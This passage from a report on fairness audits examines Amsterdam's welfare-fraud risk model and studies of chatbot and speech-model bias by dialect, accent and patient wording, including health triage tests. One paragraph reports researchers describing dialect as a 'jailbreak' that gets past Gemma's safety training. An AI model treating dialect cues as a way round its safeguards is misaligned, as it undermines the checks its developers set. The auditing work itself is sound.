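
| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
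| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because staff only have to investigate the flagged applications.

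The measures are linked, because the false positive share equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For non-Dutch applicants, 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between the measures when it compares fairness corrections to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. If the city had flagged only 41 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and a third of those flags had still been wrong, their false positive share would have fallen to 13.7 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants. The gap in the share flagged would also have narrowed, and the gap in false discovery rates would have stayed the same.

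But no imperfect model can equalize all four measures if the share of people who merit investigation differs between groups. The figures in the table imply that 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants merit investigation. Flagging fewer people in a group usually removes the weakest cases, so the remaining flags are more often right. This would widen the gap in false discovery rates, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew after the city's correction.

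### The first test and the correction

The city tested the original model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

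The city also compared the model's errors with those of its caseworkers, which developers seldom do. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women and Dutch citizens more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 600 people with a Western nationality, 270 of whom merited investigation, and 400 with a non-Western nationality, 240 of whom did. The standard version of the method has four steps.

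1. Sort the cases into four cells by nationality and outcome.
2. Calculate how many cases each cell would hold if nationality and outcome were unrelated. Here 510 of the 1,000 people merited investigation, so 51 per cent of each group would have done so.
3. Divide this expected number by the actual number to get the cell's weight.
4. Train the model again, multiplying the penalty for an error on each case by that case's weight.

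| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, did not | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions. The retrained model still did not use nationality as an input, but facts more common among non-Western applicants, such as a certain number of past addresses, might now raise the score less.

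Reweighting the training data cannot correct wrong labels. It balances the outcomes in that data but not necessarily the model's errors, so a developer has to test whether the errors are also balanced between groups. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study completed at the city in 2020 that had already found that fairness formulas do not always achieve their intended effect.

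In Amsterdam's tests, the correction appeared to work. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives. Men were still at a disadvantage, but the city had not tried to correct for sex. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive traits.

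### What happened in the pilot

When the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023, the direction of the errors reversed. This time a flag could lead to an investigation, though staff still made the final decision on benefits.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
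| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before launch | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports calls the new nationality gap substantial but gives no percentage, and it published the counts for each group in a separate dataset. Its analysis also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The correction for nationality had widened an existing gap in false positive rates for full-time parents. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

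Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform run by the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out cases that merited one. More investigations with an almost unchanged success rate would normally mean more false positives, not fewer.

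### Why the bias may have reversed

Distribution shift explains part of the pilot's poor performance. Caseworkers had already picked out the training cases as suspicious, so more than half of them merited investigation. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such a group tends to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, a problem the city could have fixed by raising it.

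That does not explain the reversal, because the test before launch, like the pilot, used ordinary applications rather than suspicious cases. Something else would have to have changed between 2021–22 and 2023, such as who applied or how investigators judged them.

The correction may have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, which could have turned a bias against non-Dutch people into one against Dutch people. If the city tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the original bias, the results could have looked better than they would on new ones. Overcorrection is a weaker explanation for the reversal by sex, since the city did not reweight for sex and men were still wrongly flagged more often after the correction.

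The pilot was also small enough that chance is a plausible cause of the reversal by sex. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. A 22 per cent gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 18 per cent of the men. One would therefore expect a pilot of this size to produce an "inconclusive" bias analysis.

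The labels are also open to doubt, because a flag counted as wrong only if staff decided that the case did not merit investigation. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that past investigations could pass on historic biases. If caseworkers had been too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would learn to treat those applicants as risky.

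The same pattern could arise without harsher judgments. Caseworkers wrongly investigated Dutch citizens more often, which suggests they may have selected some of them on weaker grounds. Fewer of those investigations would then have found a problem, and a model trained on the results would learn to score Dutch applicants as lower risk. A biased human process could therefore produce a model with the opposite bias. Neither account explains the second reversal unless staff also applied different standards in the pilot, when their decisions had consequences.

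### What the pilot could not show

The pilot did not provide a clean comparison between the model and caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, while Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with earlier human decisions about other applicants.

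The pilot could not rule out bias in smaller groups either. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. Nationality is also a poor proxy for ethnicity. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch, so the results do not show how the model treated Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities.

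Outsiders could check much of this, but only with the city's help. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists knew of. They saw no sign that officials had altered the numbers. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those in the city's own bias report, though not enough to change the findings.

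### The decision to stop

The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. This standard put the burden of proof on the city, as an equivalence test would have done, so the small sample counted against the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

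In March 2022, the Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. It argued that using age to assess risk was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. De Zwart agreed with the council. He advised the city in November 2023 that the model risked automating unequal treatment and had not been shown to be useful enough to justify that risk.

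Other specialists thought the city had set a higher standard for the model than for its staff. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, since their process was biased too. A month before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's executive had agreed, in a reply to the local audit office (*Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

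This is a strong reason to test caseworkers, but it does little to justify keeping a model that had not clearly outperformed them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told reporters the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the human rights group wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and an immediate halt to their use until the ban is in place. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it difficult to say whether they should be banned. She argues that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred, and that preventing it means addressing its deeper causes instead of adding a correction afterward.

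In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would test the city's human process by adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Unlike the 3,400 past investigations, random checks can show how often people in each group make errors, whether or not a caseworker suspects them.

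## Dialect, typing errors and accents

Amsterdam's model, like the hiring and policing systems, assessed people who were not its users. A chatbot can also fail its own users by giving some groups worse answers than others, which is a quality-of-service harm. This can happen because of how people write or speak, for example when a chatbot doesn't answer a shopper's question about a jacket. A system can also rate people more harshly because of their language, as when a screening tool rates a tenant as unreliable because of her dialect. Auditors have to test for these two harms separately because a system can cause either one without the other.

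### Testing Rufus through the Amazon app

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's US app and website. Amazon built Rufus on its own language model and connected it to the product catalog and customer reviews, so one can learn little about it by testing GPT or other models. Using only the access any customer has, the researchers opened a new account, typed every question into the app by hand and cleared the chat after each one. Grants from Apple and Renaissance Philanthropy supported their work.

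The questions came from Amazon, which had published suggested questions for shoppers and later a list of questions shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean. If a question was about a particular product, the researchers picked a product at random from the first page of search results and could then check the answer against its product page.

To vary the dialect, Harvey and colleagues could have used an existing set of tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a version in standard American English. Earlier audits had relied on these pairs, but the researchers found that they differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions, following instructions to spell out acronyms, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons, which made the text more formal. They were also told to keep swear words other than one racial slur,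 but often removed them. A search for common swear words found more in the original tweet than in its standard version in over 10 per cent of pairs. Language models tend to answer hostile text with hostile text, so a model could respond worse to the AAVE tweets even if dialect had no effect. Tweets also have little in common with questions to a shopping assistant.

The researchers instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to rewrite standard English in a chosen dialect. The rules come from a database in which 84 linguists recorded 235 features across 51 varieties of English. The program always inserts features that are obligatory in the dialect, and inserts those of middling frequency 60 per cent of the time and rare ones 30 per cent of the time. Harvey and colleagues advise against using a language model for this, because such models exaggerate dialects.

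They produced each question in standard American English and five other dialects, and then made each version progressively less formal in three steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Remove the punctuation.
3. Add typing errors by doubling, dropping or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard.

Six dialects at four levels of formality give 24 versions of each question, so the 720 prompts cover 30 questions. Rufus consistently gave the same answer to a repeated prompt, so the researchers sent each prompt once.

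The researchers graded the answers by hand for two faults. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked information. They marked it as incorrect if it contained a false statement or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to relevant text on the product page. In one incorrect answer, Rufus took "Olde TVs", a typing error for "OLED TVs", to mean a vintage style.

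### Where Rufus gave worse answers

Rufus gave significantly worse answers in three of the five dialects than in standard American English.

| Dialect | Had native speakers checked the program's output? | More unsure answers | More incorrect answers | More incorrect answers when both versions had typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | Yes | Not significant | Yes | Not significant |
| Indian English | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not significant |
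| Singaporean English | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appalachian English | Yes | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chicano English | Yes | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Typing errors widened the gaps because Rufus was worse at interpreting misspelled questions in the other dialects than in standard English. But that comparison used only 30 prompts per dialect. With two unrelated sets of 30 prompts, a test would reliably detect only a difference as large as a rise from about 10 to 40 per cent in incorrect answers. Matching the prompts makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a moderate gap.

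The main comparison had 120 prompts per dialect, but these were four versions of the same 30 questions. Rufus will probably misinterpret a question in lower case if it misinterprets the same question in capitals. If the results for the four versions had a correlation of 0.5, the 120 prompts would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The strongest results were for Singaporean English, the only dialect for which native speakers had not checked the program's grammar, so some of that gap may come from sentences that no Singaporean would write. The result for Chicano English is uninformative because the database lists few features for that dialect. Many of the "Chicano" prompts were identical to the standard ones, and Rufus could hardly have treated them differently. For Appalachian English, the program changed some sentences so heavily that the researchers thought the meaning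 had been lost and generated them again.

Harvey and colleagues traced many of the incorrect answers to missing forms of the verb "to be", which speakers of AAVE and Singaporean English often leave out. Linguists call this pattern zero copula. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6 per cent). When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69 per cent), searching for other products instead of answering.

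At the lower rate, about 2 of those 36 answers would have been wrong, so the missing verb accounts for about 23 extra errors. If all 36 prompts were in AAVE or Singaporean English, those errors add nearly 10 percentage points to the error rate across the 240 prompts in those dialects. The difference between the two rates is far too large to be chance, although the 144 prompts are probably versions of only six questions. The missing verb can't explain the results for Indian English, whose speakers don't commonly drop it.

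### What a customer's access can reveal

The audit shows that someone with an ordinary account can find a serious fault in a commercial product and describe it precisely enough for the company to fix. The researchers suggest training Rufus to handle common grammatical patterns such as a missing verb. They could not see why Rufus failed. One possibility, which an Amazon engineer could check quickly, is that Rufus sorts messages into questions and product searches, and treats a phrase with no verb as a search.

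An outsider also can't tell how many customers the fault affects. Given the 64-point difference, AAVE speakers who left out the verb in one in five such questions would have an error rate about 13 points higher than customers who never did. Amazon could find the true frequency in its logs. Harvey and colleagues accordingly present their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against Black Americans or Singaporeans. But the problem is probably not confined to generated text, since the agent tested in *Lost in Simulation* also succeeded less often with real AAVE speakers.

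Typing questions into an app is slow, so the researchers also ran automated tests on an imitation of Rufus. They built it by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions posted online as Rufus's own, though they could not confirm that these were genuine. They sent the imitation 1,620 prompts, and it also gave unsure answers more often when the prompts were in the other dialects. On prompts that both received, the imitation matched the real product more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to give an unsure answer.

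That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds if unsure answers are rare. A copy that was never unsure would agree 95 per cent of the time with a product that was unsure in 5 per cent of its answers. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not check whether its answers were correct and would not have seen the failure over the missing verb.

Rufus was still in beta testing during the audit, and Amazon may have changed it since. Harvey and colleagues do not compare their results with any dialect test by Amazon. They consider questions written by real speakers the best material for an audit, and accept generated text mainly because outsiders can seldom afford to recruit people. They say developers should not substitute generated text for real speakers when designing a product.

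### Sounding like a group or naming it

The prompts to Rufus contained only implicit cues about who was writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared implicit and explicit cues in Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. Anyone can download these models, and the researchers ran them outside any product.

Each model received 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, with an instruction to write a one-sentence response. The instruction had six versions. Three were in standard English and introduced the user as a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. One was in AAVE and another in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, both with no stated identity. The sixth, a control, was in standard English with no stated identity.

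Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma, which failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 of about 13,200 attempts. Of these failures, 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The other 1,705 were "soft" refusals, which were responses that avoided the task, such as requests for the full prompt.

| Form of the instruction | Soft refusals | Approximate share of responses |
|---|---|---|
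| Standard English, "Black" | 630 | 29% |
| Standard English, "White" or "Singaporean" (two forms combined) | 848 | 19% |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 0.7% |

The three introductions differed by a single word, so "Black" very probably made Gemma less likely to do the task. After adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence, Haq and Saldías estimate that it lowered the likelihood by 7.5 percentage points compared with "White". They think Gemma's safety training reacts to explicit mentions of identity, and they describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around that training.

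The counts support that explanation only in part. Gemma refused prompts in AAVE slightly more often than prompts in standard English with no stated identity, although Singlish did reduce refusals. Nearly all the refusals were evasions or requests for more text, so unfinished sentences may often have caused them, rather than caution about race. Haq and Saldías reply that Gemma completed many of the same sentences when the stated identity was different. This shows that the stated identity mattered, but not that a safety filter caused the difference.

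The two models also described people slightly more negatively, relative to the Wikipedia text, when prompted in AAVE or Singlish than in standard English. Asked about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman, they referred vaguely to legal trouble when the user claimed to be Black or Singaporean, but wrote that he had been convicted of corruption and gone to prison when the prompt was in dialect. Haq and Saldías treat this loss of caution as a risk to dialect speakers, though in this example the blunter answer is also more informative.

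These results don't contradict the Rufus audit. Here only the instruction was in dialect and the sentence to complete was in standard English, so the models had little dialect to interpret. Rufus had to understand a question written in dialect. The researchers also used only one AAVE sentence and one Singlish sentence for all 2,219 topics, and another sentence in the same dialect might give a different result. They drafted the sentences with the help of a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions. They caution that these synthetic prompts may not capture how native speakers write, and that the findings concern models' responses to dialect signals.

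### When a language model writes the users' questions

A less careful use of generated text can make a disparity hard to interpret. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) asked the language model Llama-2-13B to rephrase a question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking it. A small downloadable model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered by predicting from facts such as a person's job and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

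| Style that Llama imitated | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Black man | 75% |
| White man | 70% |
| White woman | 70% |
| Black woman | 60% |

Predictions were least accurate, and varied most between rephrasings, in the "Black woman" style. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence of bias in the answering model. But they don't report how many test cases they used, and with 100 per group, a difference between 70 and 60 per cent accuracy would not be statistically significant.

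The rewritten prompts are a bigger problem. In the paper's example for a Black woman, Llama wrote a caricature with words such as "edumacation", then broke off to apologize for stereotyping. The rewrite also omits the person's age, job and education, which the printed version for a white man keeps. A model that lacks those facts will predict badly whatever the style. If many of the rewrites were like this one, the study measured how poorly Llama imitates Black women more than how OpenThinker treats them. Accuracy was highest for the "Black man" style, which also doesn't suggest a simple bias against Black users.

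The study's remedies may be more useful than its measurements. One is to ask the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. Another is to rewrite each question neutrally before giving it to the model. Both made the outputs more similar across groups. A chatbot could apply the rewriting remedy by adding the missing "is" before searching Amazon's catalog. But rewriting has risks, since Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models distorted the sentiment of text in African American English.

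Phrasing can also differ between groups that share a dialect. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) reports research in which chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when prompts used language more common among women. A man who phrased his request that way would presumably get the same result, so the size of any gap between the sexes depends on how much their phrasing differs.

### Worse judgments about the writer

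In the 1960s, linguists developed the matched-guise technique to study prejudice about speech. Listeners hear the same words in different accents or dialects and rate the speaker. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models by asking them to describe the person who wrote a text. In one study that Harvey and colleagues review, GPT-4 and several older models associated tweets in AAVE with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. The paired tweets in that study also differed in swearing and formality, so dialect may not account for the whole effect.

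In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of paired tweets after being shown either one tweet at a time or both together. The bias was greater when they were shown both. A test that shows a model one applicant at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a tool that ranks applicants against each other. But the tweets appear to come from the same flawed collection, and showing two together could draw attention to a difference in swearing as easily as to one in dialect.

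In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues used text from native speakers of ten varieties of English rather than crowdworkers' translations. They sent it to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, and had native speakers evaluate the replies. Harvey and colleagues report that the replies to less prestigious varieties contained more stereotypes and were more demeaning and condescending. The two harms overlap here because the bias against the user appears in the answer the user receives.

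A newer study, by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada, tested how ten downloadable models judged a writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each in standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They recorded how strongly each model favored words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found that models can associate dialects with stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

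Using two Nigerian varieties addresses a weakness in earlier work. AAVE differs from standard American English in both prestige and the race people associate with it, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are both associated with Black speakers but differ in prestige. Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference in a model's response must come from dialect because the four versions mean the same thing. That is true only if the versions also match in tone and formality, and the crowdworkers' tweets did not. The study produced more than half a million scores, but all of them came from the same 260 sets of sentences.

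Abdullah and Orji examined the probabilities that a language model assigns to every candidate word before choosing one, rather than its finished answers. The word "shady" might become more likely for one dialect without ever appearing in the reply. Abdullah said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of outputs will not catch this kind of bias. An outsider can read these probabilities in a downloadable model, but Rufus's customers could not see them in the app.

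A hidden shift in a model's probabilities harms people only if it changes what a system does. It could change a tenant's score if a screening tool calculated scores from the probabilities, or it could change a close decision. The Dalhousie study tested models on their own, so it identifies a risk in tools built on them but does not show that any landlord's software has treated someone unfairly. An audit of the finished tool would have to compare its scores or decisions for matched applications. Orji recommends testing a model on the dialects of its actual users before releasing it to the public.

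### Accents and speech recognition

Voice adds a step at which a system can fail. Many telephone assistants first turn speech into text, then pass the text to a language model. The usual measure of the first step is the word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), error rates in the leading transcription systems are much higher when the speaker is Black than when the speaker is white. Companies use such systems to transcribe job interviews, schools use them for reading tests, and doctors use related tools to take notes during appointments.

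*Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2026) found that error rates varied widely across 26 accent groups in two popular speech models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Seamless-M4T. Other companies can download both models and build them into products. Error rates in those products could be higher or lower, because a company may add its own corrections and its customers may call from noisy streets.

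The word error rate also gives every word equal weight. If a recognizer drops the first word of "Is this jacket machine washable?", the error rate for that sentence is only 20 per cent, but what remains is "this jacket machine washable?", the kind of question that Rufus got wrong 69 per cent of the time. Dropping "the" from another sentence might do no harm. Two groups could therefore have the same word error rate and still receive answers of different quality, so an auditor should grade the final answer as well as the transcript.

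Newer models process sound directly rather than a transcript, so they can react to the voice as well as the words. Accent has little effect on how well some of them answer quiz questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) covers nine models, and in one set of its results, accuracy for American, British and Indian voices ranged from 78.75 to 80.5 per cent. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 5.25 points. In another set, accuracy was higher for a female Indian voice than for female American and British voices when the options were in their original order, but lower than for both when the order was reversed. These figures do not show a consistent penalty for an Indian accent.

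Open-ended requests can allow larger differences between groups. In *VIBE* (2026), which uses recordings of real speakers, accent changed the models' output most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed a job candidate. The average scores for how far outputs differed between accents were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate review. These figures come from a second set of recordings with only 24 speakers, but this pattern and the ranking of the models largely matched the results from the first set. The scores don't measure quality, so they can't show which speakers got worse advice.

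*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested speech models on the same questions spoken in six accents and used a language model to judge how helpful and respectful the answers were. With all the speech models pooled, accent had no significant effect on helpfulness. The judge most often picked the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents as the worst, in 52 and 45 of 238 comparisons respectively. If accent made no difference, each of the six would come last about 40 times, so these counts are not far from chance.

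The answers were almost uniformly polite. The judge saw no difference in respectfulness in 88 per cent of comparisons, so an audit that looked only for rudeness would have found very little. But one model, LFM2-Audio, showed a larger gap in helpfulness. Its answers to Southern British speakers scored highest, 0.59 points above its answers to Eastern European speakers, which scored lowest.

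## Health advice in patients' own words and over long conversations

Bad health advice can keep someone at home during an emergency. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Developers rely heavily on prepared conversations to test this advice, but real patients misspell words, leave out symptoms, dwell on irrelevant details and may not mention the important fact until several messages later.

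### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's main public test of health advice is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations that it released in 2025. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for an outside study of ChatGPT Health, 262 physicians listed types of situation, and OpenAI generated synthetic conversations from them. The conversations therefore cover topics that doctors chose but are not in patients' own words.

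The model under test writes one reply, to the last message in the conversation. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as including a necessary fact or avoiding technical jargon. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum. If the criteria were worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a reply met the first two, it would score 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent.

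HealthBench supplies every message before the model's final reply, so even a long conversation tests only that reply. It can show whether a model replies with a sensible question, but not how the model uses the answer.

In June 2026, LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that collects published results, listed three models with scores from 55.8 to 57.0, led by a preview of GPT-5.6. These scores are adjusted for length, since a long reply can meet more criteria just by including more information. On HealthBench Professional, a version focused on clinically realistic tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in July. LLMReference warns that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's HealthBench scores. Even one company's scores can depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September because it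 had misconfigured the test.

All of these scores are averages, and OpenAI's June announcement gives no results by patient group. The Astra system card includes separate tests for users under 18, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but they compare the new model with an older one, so they don't show whether teenagers get better or worse answers than adults.

OpenAI also asked physicians to reply to representative health conversations, with no time limit and with access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the first group's. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs less often and asked for needed context more often. These results are good evidence about replies to the messages OpenAI chose.

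Of the company's checks, automated monitoring of live chats comes closest to field conditions. Over two months, the share of health replies with at least one possible factual error fell by 71 per cent. The announcement's text does not give the share itself, so it could have fallen from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.29 per cent. A monitor that looks for factual errors could also approve an accurate answer to a question the patient had worded badly.

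### Typing errors, tone and sex

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice changes when a patient's writing changes but the medical facts do not. The researchers used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They excluded illnesses in which sex matters to the diagnosis.

The researchers made nine changes to each message. Five were mechanical, including typing errors, extra spaces and lower-case letters. For the other four, a small language model made the message sound uncertain, made it sound dramatic, swapped the patient's sex, or removed references to it. Four models, all now old, then answered: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

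The researchers recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or providing further medical resources. To allow for random variation, they also sent the original messages repeatedly and measured how much more often the advice changed after an alteration. The table shows some of the results for advice to manage at home.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra wrong switches to managing at home (percentage points) |
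|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed the advice almost as often as swapping the patient's sex did, but they wrongly switched it to home care far less often. Overall accuracy did not change, so measuring it alone would have missed the shift toward less care.

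The changes also affected women more than men in some respects. Most of them made models more likely to stop recommending a clinician visit for women, including women who needed one. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but more women were wrongly told to manage at home. Extra spaces led to about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men, although the researchers had added them to both groups' messages.

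Similar gaps remained after the researchers removed the patient's sex from the messages. They asked each model to guess the sex of these patients, then compared those it guessed were women with those it guessed were men.

These results are better evidence that the models were fragile than of how real groups fare. Gourabathina and colleagues use typing errors and extra spaces to imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience of technology, but no one from those groups wrote the messages. The dramatic versions were 10 to 15 per cent longer than the originals, so the rewriting may have added content as well as changing the tone. A small language model extracted the recommendations from the answers. Clinicians' answers were available for only 80 per cent of the cancer cases and 60 per cent of the Reddit posts.

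The researchers then tested diagnosis in conversation, using 1,333 cases and a language model that played the patient. They made seven of the nine changes, leaving out the two that altered tone because clinicians had written the cases. On average, the changes lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points in multi-turn conversations and by 7.5 points when the diagnosing model received the whole case as a written summary. These two figures are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem. Accuracy gaps between men and women that existed with the original text tended to persist, but they narrowed when the researchers swapped or removed the patient's sex.

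In conversation, every change lowered accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.1 points, whether it swapped the patient's sex or put the text in capital letters. Since such different changes had similar effects, the models may be sensitive to any alteration, or some step common to all the altered runs may have lowered accuracy.

Doctors may also react to a patient's tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides cases for comparing clinicians' and models' decisions under the same changes in patient sex, style and format.

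### Triage by ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers typed cases into the website and asked for one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently decided the right answers and agreed closely.

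The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They produced 16 variants of each version by changing four things: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, transport or time off work. This gave 960 responses.

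ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent). All 64 involved either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a later test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. When patients could have stayed at home, it told them to see a doctor in 83 of 128 responses.

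The table gives all eight planned tests of the four factors. Clear cases have one right answer, and borderline cases have two acceptable answers. The figures for clear cases cover only those in which the patient needed to see a doctor within 48 hours.

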